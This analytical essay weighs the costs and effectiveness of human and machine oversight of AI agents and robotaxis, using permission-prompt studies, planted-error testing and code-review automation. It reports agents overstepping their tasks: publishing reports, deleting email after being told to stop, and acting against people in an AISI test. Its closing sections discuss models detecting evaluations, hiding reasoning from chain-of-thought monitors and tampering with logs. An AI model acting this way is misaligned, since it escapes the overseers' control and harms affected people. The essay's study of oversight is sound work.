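Suppose, with invented figures, that staff resolve an average inquiry for $6. An agent costs 50 cents per inquiry and escalates 30% of inquiries to staff, who must read the earlier conversation at a cost of another $1 each time. If the escalated inquiries are of average difficulty, the average cost per inquiry is $2.60, a saving of 57%. If they are the hard ones and take staff twice as long to resolve, the average is $4.40. If, in addition, 5% of the customers whom the agent handles alone get a wrong answer that staff would have avoided, at a cost of $20 each, the average rises to $5.10 and the saving falls to 15%.

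Having a person handle every conversation with AI assistance could save as much. Lijo cites a study in which less-skilled support staff resolved 30% more inquiries per hour with AI assistance. That would reduce the $6 cost to about $4.60, or $5.10 after adding the same 50-cent charge for the AI. The most skilled staff gained little or no speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly, so this arrangement suits beginners better than experts.

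The escalation rate alone can't show whether an agent is improving. If the operator in the example has its agent keep another 10% of inquiries, it saves $1.30 in staff costs per inquiry, averaged over all inquiries. Even if the agent gets half of these extra inquiries wrong, the errors cost $1 per inquiry on the same basis, so the operator still saves $0.30. If customers bear the $20 cost of each error, the operator saves the full $1.30 however many answers are wrong.

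## Testing whether the human check catches errors

Most estimates of a review's value assume that a reviewer who looks for an error will find it. A check that catches nothing costs as much as one that works. People also tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so as a machine improves, a company may pay the same wages for a less effective check.

### Why attention falls when the machine is usually right

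*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which covers industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, describes how a company automates a process because the machine controls it better than the operator does, and then asks the operator to make sure that the machine is working. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance (sustained attention to rare events), Bainbridge writes that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which very little happens. Operators also stop checking equipment that has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

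An operator who seldom takes control also gets worse at it, and usually has to take over when something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training. That training is part of the cost of human fallback, even if the operator rarely intervenes.

Later experiments, in which people searched images for a target such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag, separated the effect of rarity from that of long hours. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites similar increases across many tasks, and earlier findings that radiologists and airport screeners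 show much the same pattern as novices. The main cause is that people who rarely see a target demand more evidence before they report one.

Suppose a machine's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and the reviewer's miss rate rises from 10% to 35% as a result. The share of finished work with errors falls from 1% to 0.35%, so customers are better off. But the reviewer now catches 0.65 errors per 100 items instead of nine. If each item takes as long to check as before, each error caught costs about 14 times as much.

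People who supervise AI agents make similar mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote Python programs with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the visible tests didn't detect. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 defects, and in 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor measure of how well the check works. Better programmers caught more defects, but people with more experience using AI agents did not.

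Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairs, so participants might not have caught the remaining defects even with five more minutes. A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the order of the tasks made no difference to the overall catch rate.

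### Anthropic's study of permission prompts

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default to approve each command or file change. In the alternative, auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews proposed actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. In one case inside Anthropic, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the classifier blocked the attempt.

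Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two methods. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier.

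The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic also published the number of commands that only one of them blocked, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table.

| Dangerous commands | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If both the tester and the classifier had needed to approve each command, they would have blocked 943, or 89.6%, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 13.6% overall.

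Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the quickest to click, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop.

Anthropic sells the product and has an interest in the result. It says that teams and enterprises using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer would. But knowing that someone was watching might have made them more careful. The true rate for working developers could be well above 13.6%, but it would have to be more than six times that to match the classifier's.

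A catch rate also doesn't measure false alarms, so a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives both figures for an earlier version of the classifier. It blocked 0.4% of the actions in ordinary work by Anthropic's employees, but let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the missed cases, it identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as approved by the user. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully.

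Few people seem to do that. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of these commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and those sessions would have no check at all without the classifier.

Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

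This is weaker evidence than the experiment because Anthropic didn't randomly assign sessions to manual approval or auto mode. Developers may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. If the safety systems flag many auto-mode sessions in which nothing serious happened, the percentage of flagged sessions with serious harm also falls, even if the number of harmful sessions stays the same. The figures don't show how often harm occurs in all sessions, flagged or not.

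On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Administrators at large companies could still choose the mode. Claude Code still falls back to manual approval by a person if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

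### Where attention does more good

Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. A rejected plan isn't necessarily a caught error, because the user may prefer another approach. But people evidently read plans, and they can redirect the work before the agent starts it.

A plan also gives users more information than most permission prompts do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most permission prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which is the least informative format. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them.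 In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect clear (a few reports fall into both groups).

People did better in a study where harmful actions were common and the prompts explained them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the task, and every prompt described the action in plain language. Participants who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. These actions were also very different from dangerous computer commands, so comparing this result with Anthropic's 13.6% doesn't isolate the effect of rarity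 or of wording.

These participants took 142 seconds to make 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. At that pace, 50 permission prompts would take almost seven minutes, which a user could spend reading a plan instead.

In another of Yan's groups, an AI model approved eight actions itself and passed ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. The participants then approved 46% of those seven, so a good filter doesn't guarantee a good result if the person making the final decision often approves what it passes on. Prompts fell by 44%, but total time fell by only 16%, because people took 12 seconds over each remaining decision. If the model had refused the ten actions instead, it would have stopped every overreach, but also three of the 11 actions that the task required.

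Experienced users of Claude Code already approve fewer actions manually and interrupt more often. In data Anthropic published in February 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages) to about 9%. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

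Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. It argues that a rule requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The permission-prompt study supports that argument, although the usage data alone can't show that experienced users catch more errors. They may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and they may have stopped approving each action because they were tired of it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals can reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving, and that software shouldn't treat them as permission for future actions.

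Interrupting an agent works only if there is time. A user who notices that an agent has misunderstood a task can stop it and undo the work, but a command that deletes a database takes effect at once. Yan mentions a safety researcher whose agent began deleting real email despite an instruction to ask first, and kept going when told to stop. Reviewing the finished code doesn't solve this either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code.

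People are therefore probably best used to review plans, finished work and the few actions that would be very hard to reverse. An automated check is better suited to the hundreds of routine commands in between, where people mostly click "approve".

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

Remote assistants for robotaxis answer requests instead of watching for rare events, but they can still be wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an error in Austin, Texas, on the morning of January 12, 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it and sent remote assistants a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in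 Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, so the assistant wasn't the only one to get it wrong. The board has not yet determined the probable cause, but the assistant was in the United States, so working from abroad can't explain the mistake. The car had already done the right thing before it contacted the assistant.

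A human check can add errors as well as remove them. Suppose that, in situations where a car asks for confirmation, its own choice would be right 99% of the time and a human assistant's answer is right 98% of the time. A car that always follows the answer makes twice as many mistakes in those situations as one that never asks, and the company also pays for the assistant. The check helps only if the assistant is more reliable than the car in those situations, or if the car can recognize and reject bad advice.

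One incident doesn't show how often assistants are wrong, and Waymo's trouble with school buses also involves its software. The company had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software after similar incidents. In November 2026, the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the inquiry concerns whether the update worked, and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had installed it. It is not known how many of them involved an assistant. In Austin, at least, the assistant failed to prevent the kind of mistake that the software was already known to make.

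### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

A company can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors in what they review. Airports already do this with a system described in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), which adds a fictitious gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test, and a screener whose monthly score falls too low has to retrain. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes the same kind of test for people who oversee AI agents. It also suggests tracking whether they spend less time on each review while approving just as much, a warning sign the company can detect without planting errors.

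The planted errors should resemble the real ones that would do the most damage, such as those in the company's own incident records. They must also be harmless if missed. As in Anthropic's experiment, the software can change what the reviewer sees without changing what the agent does. For remote assistants, a company could replay recorded scenes in which it knows the right answer. The company should spread the tests over the whole shift and record the time of each one, how long the reviewer took, and how many harmless items the reviewer stopped.

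Planted errors can improve a human check as well as measure it, but they are more reliable for measuring. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, people found 68.0% of rare targets without planted ones and 75.6% with them. In another experiment, planting did not help people find a type of target that was never planted. The participants were students looking for letters on a screen. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

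A company that wants an accurate measurement should plant few errors, because reviewers who see many start to expect them. It should also tell reviewers about the tests and identify each planted error afterwards. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the machine. Feedback on every item could also make reviewers miss more errors. In experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, it led people to miss more rare targets, probably because it repeatedly confirmed that nothing was there.

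With the catch rate, the company can calculate what it pays for each real error that its reviewers stop:

**cost per error caught = cost of checking one item ÷ (share of items with an error × catch rate)**

The check is worth paying for if this is less than the extra cost of an error that escapes.

In this invented example, ten people review an agent's actions in eight-hour shifts. Each review takes 30 seconds and costs 25 cents, and one action in 500 is a harmful error, so the company spends $125 on reviews for every error the agent makes. An error that gets through costs $400 more than one a reviewer stops, so the check pays for itself only if reviewers catch at least about 31% of errors. Over three months, the company plants 400 errors, 100 in each two-hour quarter of the shift.

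| Hours into the shift | Planted errors caught | Cost per real error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 60 of 100 | $208 |
| 2–4 | 50 of 100 | $250 |
| 4–6 | 30 of 100 | $417 |
| 6–8 | 20 of 100 | $625 |
| Whole shift | 160 of 400 | $313 |

On average the check pays for itself, but in the last two hours of the day it clearly costs more than it saves. The catch rate in the two hours before that is too close to the 31% threshold to judge, because with 100 tests in each period the rates are accurate only to within about ten percentage points.

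If each planted error takes 15 minutes to prepare, preparing and reviewing all 400 costs about $3,100, or 2% of the reviewers' wages for the period. The planted errors raise the share of harmful-looking actions only from 0.2% to about 0.27%.

The company's best response depends on whether its reviewers have other work to do. Each reviewer now handles 960 actions a shift and catches errors worth about $67 more than the shift's wages. If reviewers switch to other tasks after four hours and fresh colleagues take over, the gain on the same 960 actions rises to about $182. If the company has no other tasks for them, it pays for twice as many hours and loses about $58.

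False alarms add to the cost. If reviewers stop 1% of harmless actions and each delay costs $5, the company spends $150 instead of $125 for every harmful action attempted, and reviewers must catch at least 38% of harmful actions to justify the check.

The company should also count only the errors that nothing else would have caught. If it already had a classifier as good as Anthropic's, and its reviewers added as little as Anthropic's testers did (six commands in 1,053), each additional error caught would cost about $22,000. That figure is rough because it depends on so few commands. But if the true cost is close to that, having a person approve every action the classifier allows would make sense only where a single mistake could do tens of thousands of dollars of damage.

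## How the cost of oversight creates pressure to remove people

A company has good reason to stop paying for a check that catches almost nothing. But it may also stop paying for one that works, if other people bear most of the cost of the errors. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this will become common, because AI systems are getting cheaper while the people who can judge their work are not. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work.)

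### The argument step by step

The model gives every task two costs. The cost to automate is what an agent costs to do the task. In the simplest version of the model, it equals the task's difficulty divided by the available computing power, so doubling the computing power halves it. The cost to verify is what a person costs to judge the result:

**cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback time ÷ expert's experience**

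Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether a piece of work succeeded. It is milliseconds for a program that won't compile and years for a venture-capital investment. Experienced people can predict the outcome sooner, but they charge more. If someone with four times the experience checks work in a quarter of the time but charges eight times as much per hour, each check costs twice as much.

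A firm uses an agent if the agent costs less than a worker. It can afford to check the agent's work if checking costs less than its verification budget, the most it will pay for safety on that task. Suppose there are ten tasks. Agents are cheaper than workers at eight, the firm can afford to check five, and four meet both conditions and make up the verifiable share. The other four tasks that agents do more cheaply are in what Catalini and colleagues call the runaway risk zone, where using an agent saves money but checking its work costs too much.

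Their overall measure of risk is the measurability gap, the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can affordably check. Here it is 80% minus 50%, or 30 percentage points. This understates the risk in this case, since agents can cheaply do 40% of the tasks without people being able to affordably check them.

The model assumes that firms deploy agents on these tasks anyway. Some of the resulting work looks good but isn't what anyone wanted, and Catalini and colleagues call the harm from it the "Trojan Horse" externality. An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. Its size is

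**harmful output = misaligned share × unverified share × total agent work**

Misaligned work is work that departs from what people intended. If agents produce 1,000 units of work, a tenth of it is misaligned, and people verify half of it, the harmful output is 50 units, assuming reviewers catch all the bad work they see. If they caught only 13.6% of it, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the harmful output would be 93 units, compared with 100 if nobody checked anything.

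Two other effects widen the gap over time. People learn to judge work by doing routine versions of it, so fewer people become experts when agents take over the routine work. Experts' corrections also become training data, which makes their field cheaper to automate.

### Which steps have evidence behind them

Catalini and colleagues prove that agents can do more work as computing power grows, while people's ability to check that work stays limited by their experience. The proof depends on their formulas for the costs of automating and checking work, which they don't estimate from data. They describe the later part of the paper, on firms' incentives, liability and insurance, as a sketch that they will develop in full in a future version.

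The formula for verification probably overstates the cost of checking work whose results take a long time to appear. It includes the expert's wage for the whole feedback time, on the grounds that the expert remains responsible until the outcome is known. But a doctor who approves a treatment sees other patients while waiting for the result. The doctor may want extra pay for the risk, but not a full wage for the whole wait.

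There is better evidence that checking has become a bottleneck, at least in software. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that over a year the average code change at Meta roughly doubled in length and each developer submitted 51% more changes, which means about three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within a day fell over the same period. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

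As evidence for the loss of future experts, Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. The decline fits their account of training, but it doesn't show that anyone has become worse at checking work. They also don't measure how much of the damage from unchecked work falls on people outside the firm, although their conclusion depends heavily on that share.

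### When a firm drops a check worth having

A firm that bears only part of the damage from errors may drop human review even when the review prevents more damage than it costs. Suppose a review costs $90, errors occur in 2% of jobs, review catches 80% of them, and each error that escapes causes $10,000 of damage. Review then prevents an average of $160 of damage per job, which is more than its cost. But a firm that bears only 40% of the damage gains just $64 from review, so it drops it. This saves the firm an average of $26 per job and costs other people $96.

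The firm's side of the decision is

**value of review to the firm = share of damage it bears × error rate × catch rate × cost of an error**

| Share of damage the firm bears | Errors caught | Cost of review | Value to the firm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | $90 | $64 | Drop |
| 60% | 80% | $90 | $96 | Keep |
| 40% | 100% | $90 | $80 | Drop |
| 50% | 80% | $90 | $80 | Drop |
| 50% | 95% | $90 | $95 | Keep |
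| 40% | 80% | $60 | $64 | Keep |

If the firm bears 40% of the damage, even a perfect review isn't worth $90 to it. A better catch rate changes the decision only if the firm bears at least 45% of the damage. With the original catch rate, the review is worth $90 only if the firm bears more than 56%. Courts and regulators can raise the share by making the firm liable, and customers can raise it by leaving after a bad error.

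Insurance can weaken or strengthen a firm's incentive to keep human review. If the firm insures its own 40% of the damage at a flat premium, it no longer gains anything from preventing errors. If the insurer gives a discount for reviewing, the fair discount is $64, which is still too little to justify the review. But if the law requires the firm to insure all of the damage, including other people's losses, the fair discount is $160 and the firm keeps the review. To set either discount, the insurer must be able to tell whether the reviews happen and how much they catch.

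Compulsory insurance is most useful against rare disasters. A firm with $4 million in assets that causes $10 million of damage can pay for only 40% of it, no matter how strict the liability law is.

As the machine improves, human review eventually stops being worth its cost to society. This happens when the error rate falls to about 1.1%, but the firm stops reviewing at 2.8%. If errors halve every 2.2 to 2.8 years, the pace Mertens and colleagues estimated for the leading language models' failures, the firm removes the reviewer about three or four years too soon.

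### Four ways to spend less on oversight

A firm that finds a $90 review too expensive can give each reviewer more cases, hire cheaper reviewers, use a machine check instead, or stop checking. The table continues the example with invented costs and catch rates for each option. In the table, the gain to everyone includes the firm's own gain.

| Response | Cost per job | Errors caught | Escaped errors per 10,000 jobs | Net gain to the firm | Net gain to everyone |
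|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | $90 | 80% | 40 | −$26 | $70 |
| Twice as many cases per reviewer | $45 | 65% | 70 | $7 | $85 |
| Cheaper reviewers | $60 | 80% | 40 | $4 | $100 |
| Machine check | $2 | 60% | 80 | $46 | $118 |
| No check | $0 | 0% | 200 | $0 | $0 |

Robotaxi companies have mostly *spread people over more cases*. Pony.ai went from three vehicles per operator, the ratio in China's original guidelines, to 20. This need not make the service less safe if operators had time to spare or the cars need less help, but it does if each case needs as much attention as before and operators hurry. In the table, hurried reviewers miss 30 more errors per 10,000 jobs, but the savings in wages are larger than the cost of those errors.

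Waymo's use of assistants in the Philippines is a case of *hiring cheaper people*. This reduces safety only if the assistants make more mistakes or work under worse conditions. Lower wages can also lead a firm to keep a check it would otherwise drop. In the example, the firm keeps the $60 reviewers as long as they catch at least 75% of errors.

Anthropic replaced a human check with a machine check when it let a classifier approve Claude Code's actions. The classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did, so a machine check can make the work safer as well as cheaper. But a firm also has a reason to install a poor one, because the firm recovers the cost of the $2 check in the table if the check catches just 2.5% of errors.

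A machine check is also less useful if it has the same blind spots as the machine that did the work. Suppose two checks each catch 80% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, 4% of errors escape both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 20% escape, and the second check adds nothing. Catalini and colleagues include a large penalty for such shared mistakes in their model, but they assume its size. In the survey that Kerner describes, 47% of respondents said their organizations already rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched a code review product in November 2026, so it now sells agents for both writing and reviewing code.

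A firm that drops a check loses whatever the check used to catch. That loss can be nothing, as when Claude Sonnet reviewed 140 briefs with no natural errors in them, or it can be large. If the firm never measured the check's catch rate, it won't know which.

The best arrangement may combine two of these responses. Once the machine check has caught 60% of the errors, having a person review every job would prevent at most $64 of damage per job, which is less than the $90 the review costs, so it isn't worthwhile even for society as a whole. But if half of the remaining errors are in the riskiest tenth of jobs, reviewing one of those jobs prevents $320 of damage. The firm would have borne $128 of that, which is more than the review costs. Checking every job by machine and having a person review the riskiest tenth then costs $11 a job and catches 76% of errors. The firm gains about $50 a job and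 society as a whole gains $141, more than under any response in the table.

### How software teams have changed code review

In code review, another engineer reads a change before it becomes part of the product. This made economic sense because reading code was quicker than writing it. In *Agentic Code Review*, Addy Osmani (writing as addyo) points out that agents have reversed this, because they can write a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph.

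In 2025, GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* promised that developers would always make the final decision on adding code. By June 2026, *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argued that coding agents were now capable enough to make human review unnecessary for software quality.

Meta has ended human review for some code changes. Its system, RADAR, applies three tests to most changes written by automated tools. Fixed rules first exclude sensitive code, such as code subject to financial-reporting controls. A statistical model then estimates how likely the change is to cause trouble, and only the safest 20% or 50% continue, depending on the tool's record. Finally, a language model checks whether everything in the change is of a safe kind, such as removing unused code, and its confidence score must be at least 8 out of 10. People review any change that fails a test. For changes written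 by people, only the safest 5% qualify by default.

By May 2026, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and let through more than 331,000. Meta later reversed the changes RADAR reviewed a third as often as other changes, and they caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. The comparison mostly shows that RADAR picks safe changes, and Adams and colleagues don't present it as the effect of removing people. In their example, the riskiest 10% of changes, as ranked by the statistical model, contain 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then cause incidents about a fourteenth as often as the riskiest 10%, even if people reviewed every change in the same way.

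PyTorch, an open-source project for building AI systems, has adopted a similar scheme. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that an AI reviewer can now approve changes from the project's maintainers.

The Claude Code team has gone further, without abolishing human approval. Wang (2026) explains in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that one set of agents looks for bugs, another votes on whether each finding is real, and a separate check covers security. A classifier then decides whether the change needs approval from no one, one person or two, though some parts of the code always need a person. The team wants most changes to involve at most one human, who can be the author. It also tracks how many changes it reverses and how many incidents occur, because repairs can use up the time saved on review.

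From June to September 2026, the number of changes the team accepted more than doubled, while the share it had to reverse fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but the team also improved its automated checks and its methods for undoing mistakes in that period, so the figures don't isolate the effect of less human reading. If the number of changes had exactly doubled and the share reversed had fallen by exactly 40%, total reversals would still have risen by 20%. Neither figure includes mistakes that nobody has found yet.

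Paying people to read every change to Anthropic's main code repository would be very expensive. The repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, went from about 2,500 changes a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. At ten minutes per change, reading 30,000 a day would take 625 people working eight hours each.

Code review also teaches engineers how the product works. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's view that nobody keeps a complete picture of the code in their head. *Here’s What Happened When I Revisited Our Code Review Experiment* describes what happened when a team at the software firm Atomic Object made human review optional. The AI reviewers were good at catching bugs, but they approved working code without suggesting improvements, and team members knew less about each other's work. According to the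 article, a team under pressure to deliver rarely makes time for anything optional. This is one team's experience, but it supports Catalini and colleagues' concern that people lose the knowledge they need to check a machine.

A human check can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a company's audit, reports on 263 changes at the financial start-up Bashi AI that needed a second person's approval. For 71 of them, the only approvals came from an AI agent using the technical lead's account, and GitHub recorded these as the lead's own. Giving the agent a separate account would have prevented this, whereas better reviewing would not.

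Some organizations have tightened oversight after a failure. Meta builds this into RADAR. One of Meta's AI tools follows standard instructions for each type of change, and their output can skip human review only if they have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days. Meta permanently bars some instructions that have caused incidents. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that agents in a cybersecurity test had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest tests, restricted agents' internet access and introduced real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work. In both cases, the organization that paid for the extra oversight could see the failure and trace it to a cause.

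### Why the person may stay

Keeping people can be cheaper than removing them, even for a firm that ignores harm to others. Li and co-authors found that partial automation can cost less than full automation because the last improvements in accuracy are expensive. The incentive to remove someone also depends on how much that person costs.

Suppose an extra collision costs $100,000 and the robotaxi company pays all of it. Removing a driver who costs $1.76 a mile saves money if it causes fewer than one extra collision every 57,000 miles. Removing remote assistants who cost 9 cents a mile saves money only if it causes fewer than one every 1.1 million miles. If cheaper overseas assistants bring the average down to 6 cents a mile, the limit is one every 1.7 million miles. The company therefore has much less reason to take risks to remove a cheap, shared pool of assistants than to remove drivers.

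The total saving still grows with the fleet. At $30 an hour, Waymo's 70 posts cost about $18 million a year, compared with the $120 million estimated earlier for 20,000 vehicles. If a $50 million engineering project halved the number of assistants, it would take more than five years to pay for itself in the smaller fleet but only ten months in the larger one. But better engineering reduces the need for help, so this pressure doesn't have to make the cars less safe.

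The pressure to remove people is stronger in office work, where review takes up a larger share of the remaining time as an agent's drafts improve. The reviewer then becomes the largest expense while finding fewer errors.

Customers and manufacturers can also insist on a person, as the truck maker Paccar did with Aurora's observers, though Aurora then bought trucks from another maker. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to keep expert reviewers where failures are expensive for the firm itself, as in healthcare, finance and defense. They also think strict liability would lead AI suppliers to compete by guaranteeing results, which they could do profitably only with good checks. But if customers can't tell a well-checked product from a badly checked one, they will buy the cheaper one.

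### Where the comparison with vehicles breaks down

A robotaxi company that employs too few assistants usually finds out quickly, because cars stop in the street, passengers complain and city officials call. In the model's terms, the feedback time is short. A company with too few people reviewing its agents may notice only that its costs have fallen, because a wrong figure in a contract can go unnoticed for months. Vehicles also make mistakes that are easy to miss, such as passing a stopped school bus, but most of their failures to proceed are easy to see.

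Vehicles also have a safe stop, which developers have spent years defining. An agent can stop too, but only if it detects that something is wrong, and one that misunderstands its task may finish it without signaling a problem. People can undo much of an agent's work, unlike a collision. The Claude Code team tries new features on Anthropic's own employees first and can switch many of them off quickly. Some agent actions are still irreversible, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

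The most important difference is in the machine checks that replace people. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical setup in which one advanced AI agent monitors another. The monitor reads the other agent's actions and often its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down while working. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended, and warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

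Monitoring appears to be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. One problem is that models can tell when someone is testing them. In 96% of cases in an AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A company that tests its agent by planting a tempting opportunity to misbehave may therefore learn little about how the agent behaves at other times.

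OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two reasons models might become harder to monitor. A model that can solve problems without writing down its reasoning leaves less for a monitor to read, and a model that can control what it writes could leave out anything incriminating. OpenAI found that better base models are more capable without written reasoning, and that some common training methods can increase a model's control over the reasoning it writes. It calls these abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but concludes that both suggest models become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent.

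*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) reports that agents are still relatively bad at hiding what they do, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning. In one case that Rein links to, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Rein worries that a capable agent could tamper with such evidence, and therefore argues that companies should protect logging systems as carefully as other critical infrastructure. Robotaxi companies have no comparable reason to expect their cars to alter crash data.

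A machine check that is good enough today may therefore get worse as the agents it monitors improve, and the firm may have little incentive to respond. In the earlier example, a $2 machine check that catches 60% of errors produces a combined gain to everyone of $118 a job, compared with $70 from a $90 human review. If the machine's catch rate falls to 30%, its combined gain drops to $58, and human review becomes the better choice overall. But the firm still gains $22 a job from the machine check and would lose $26 a job with human review.
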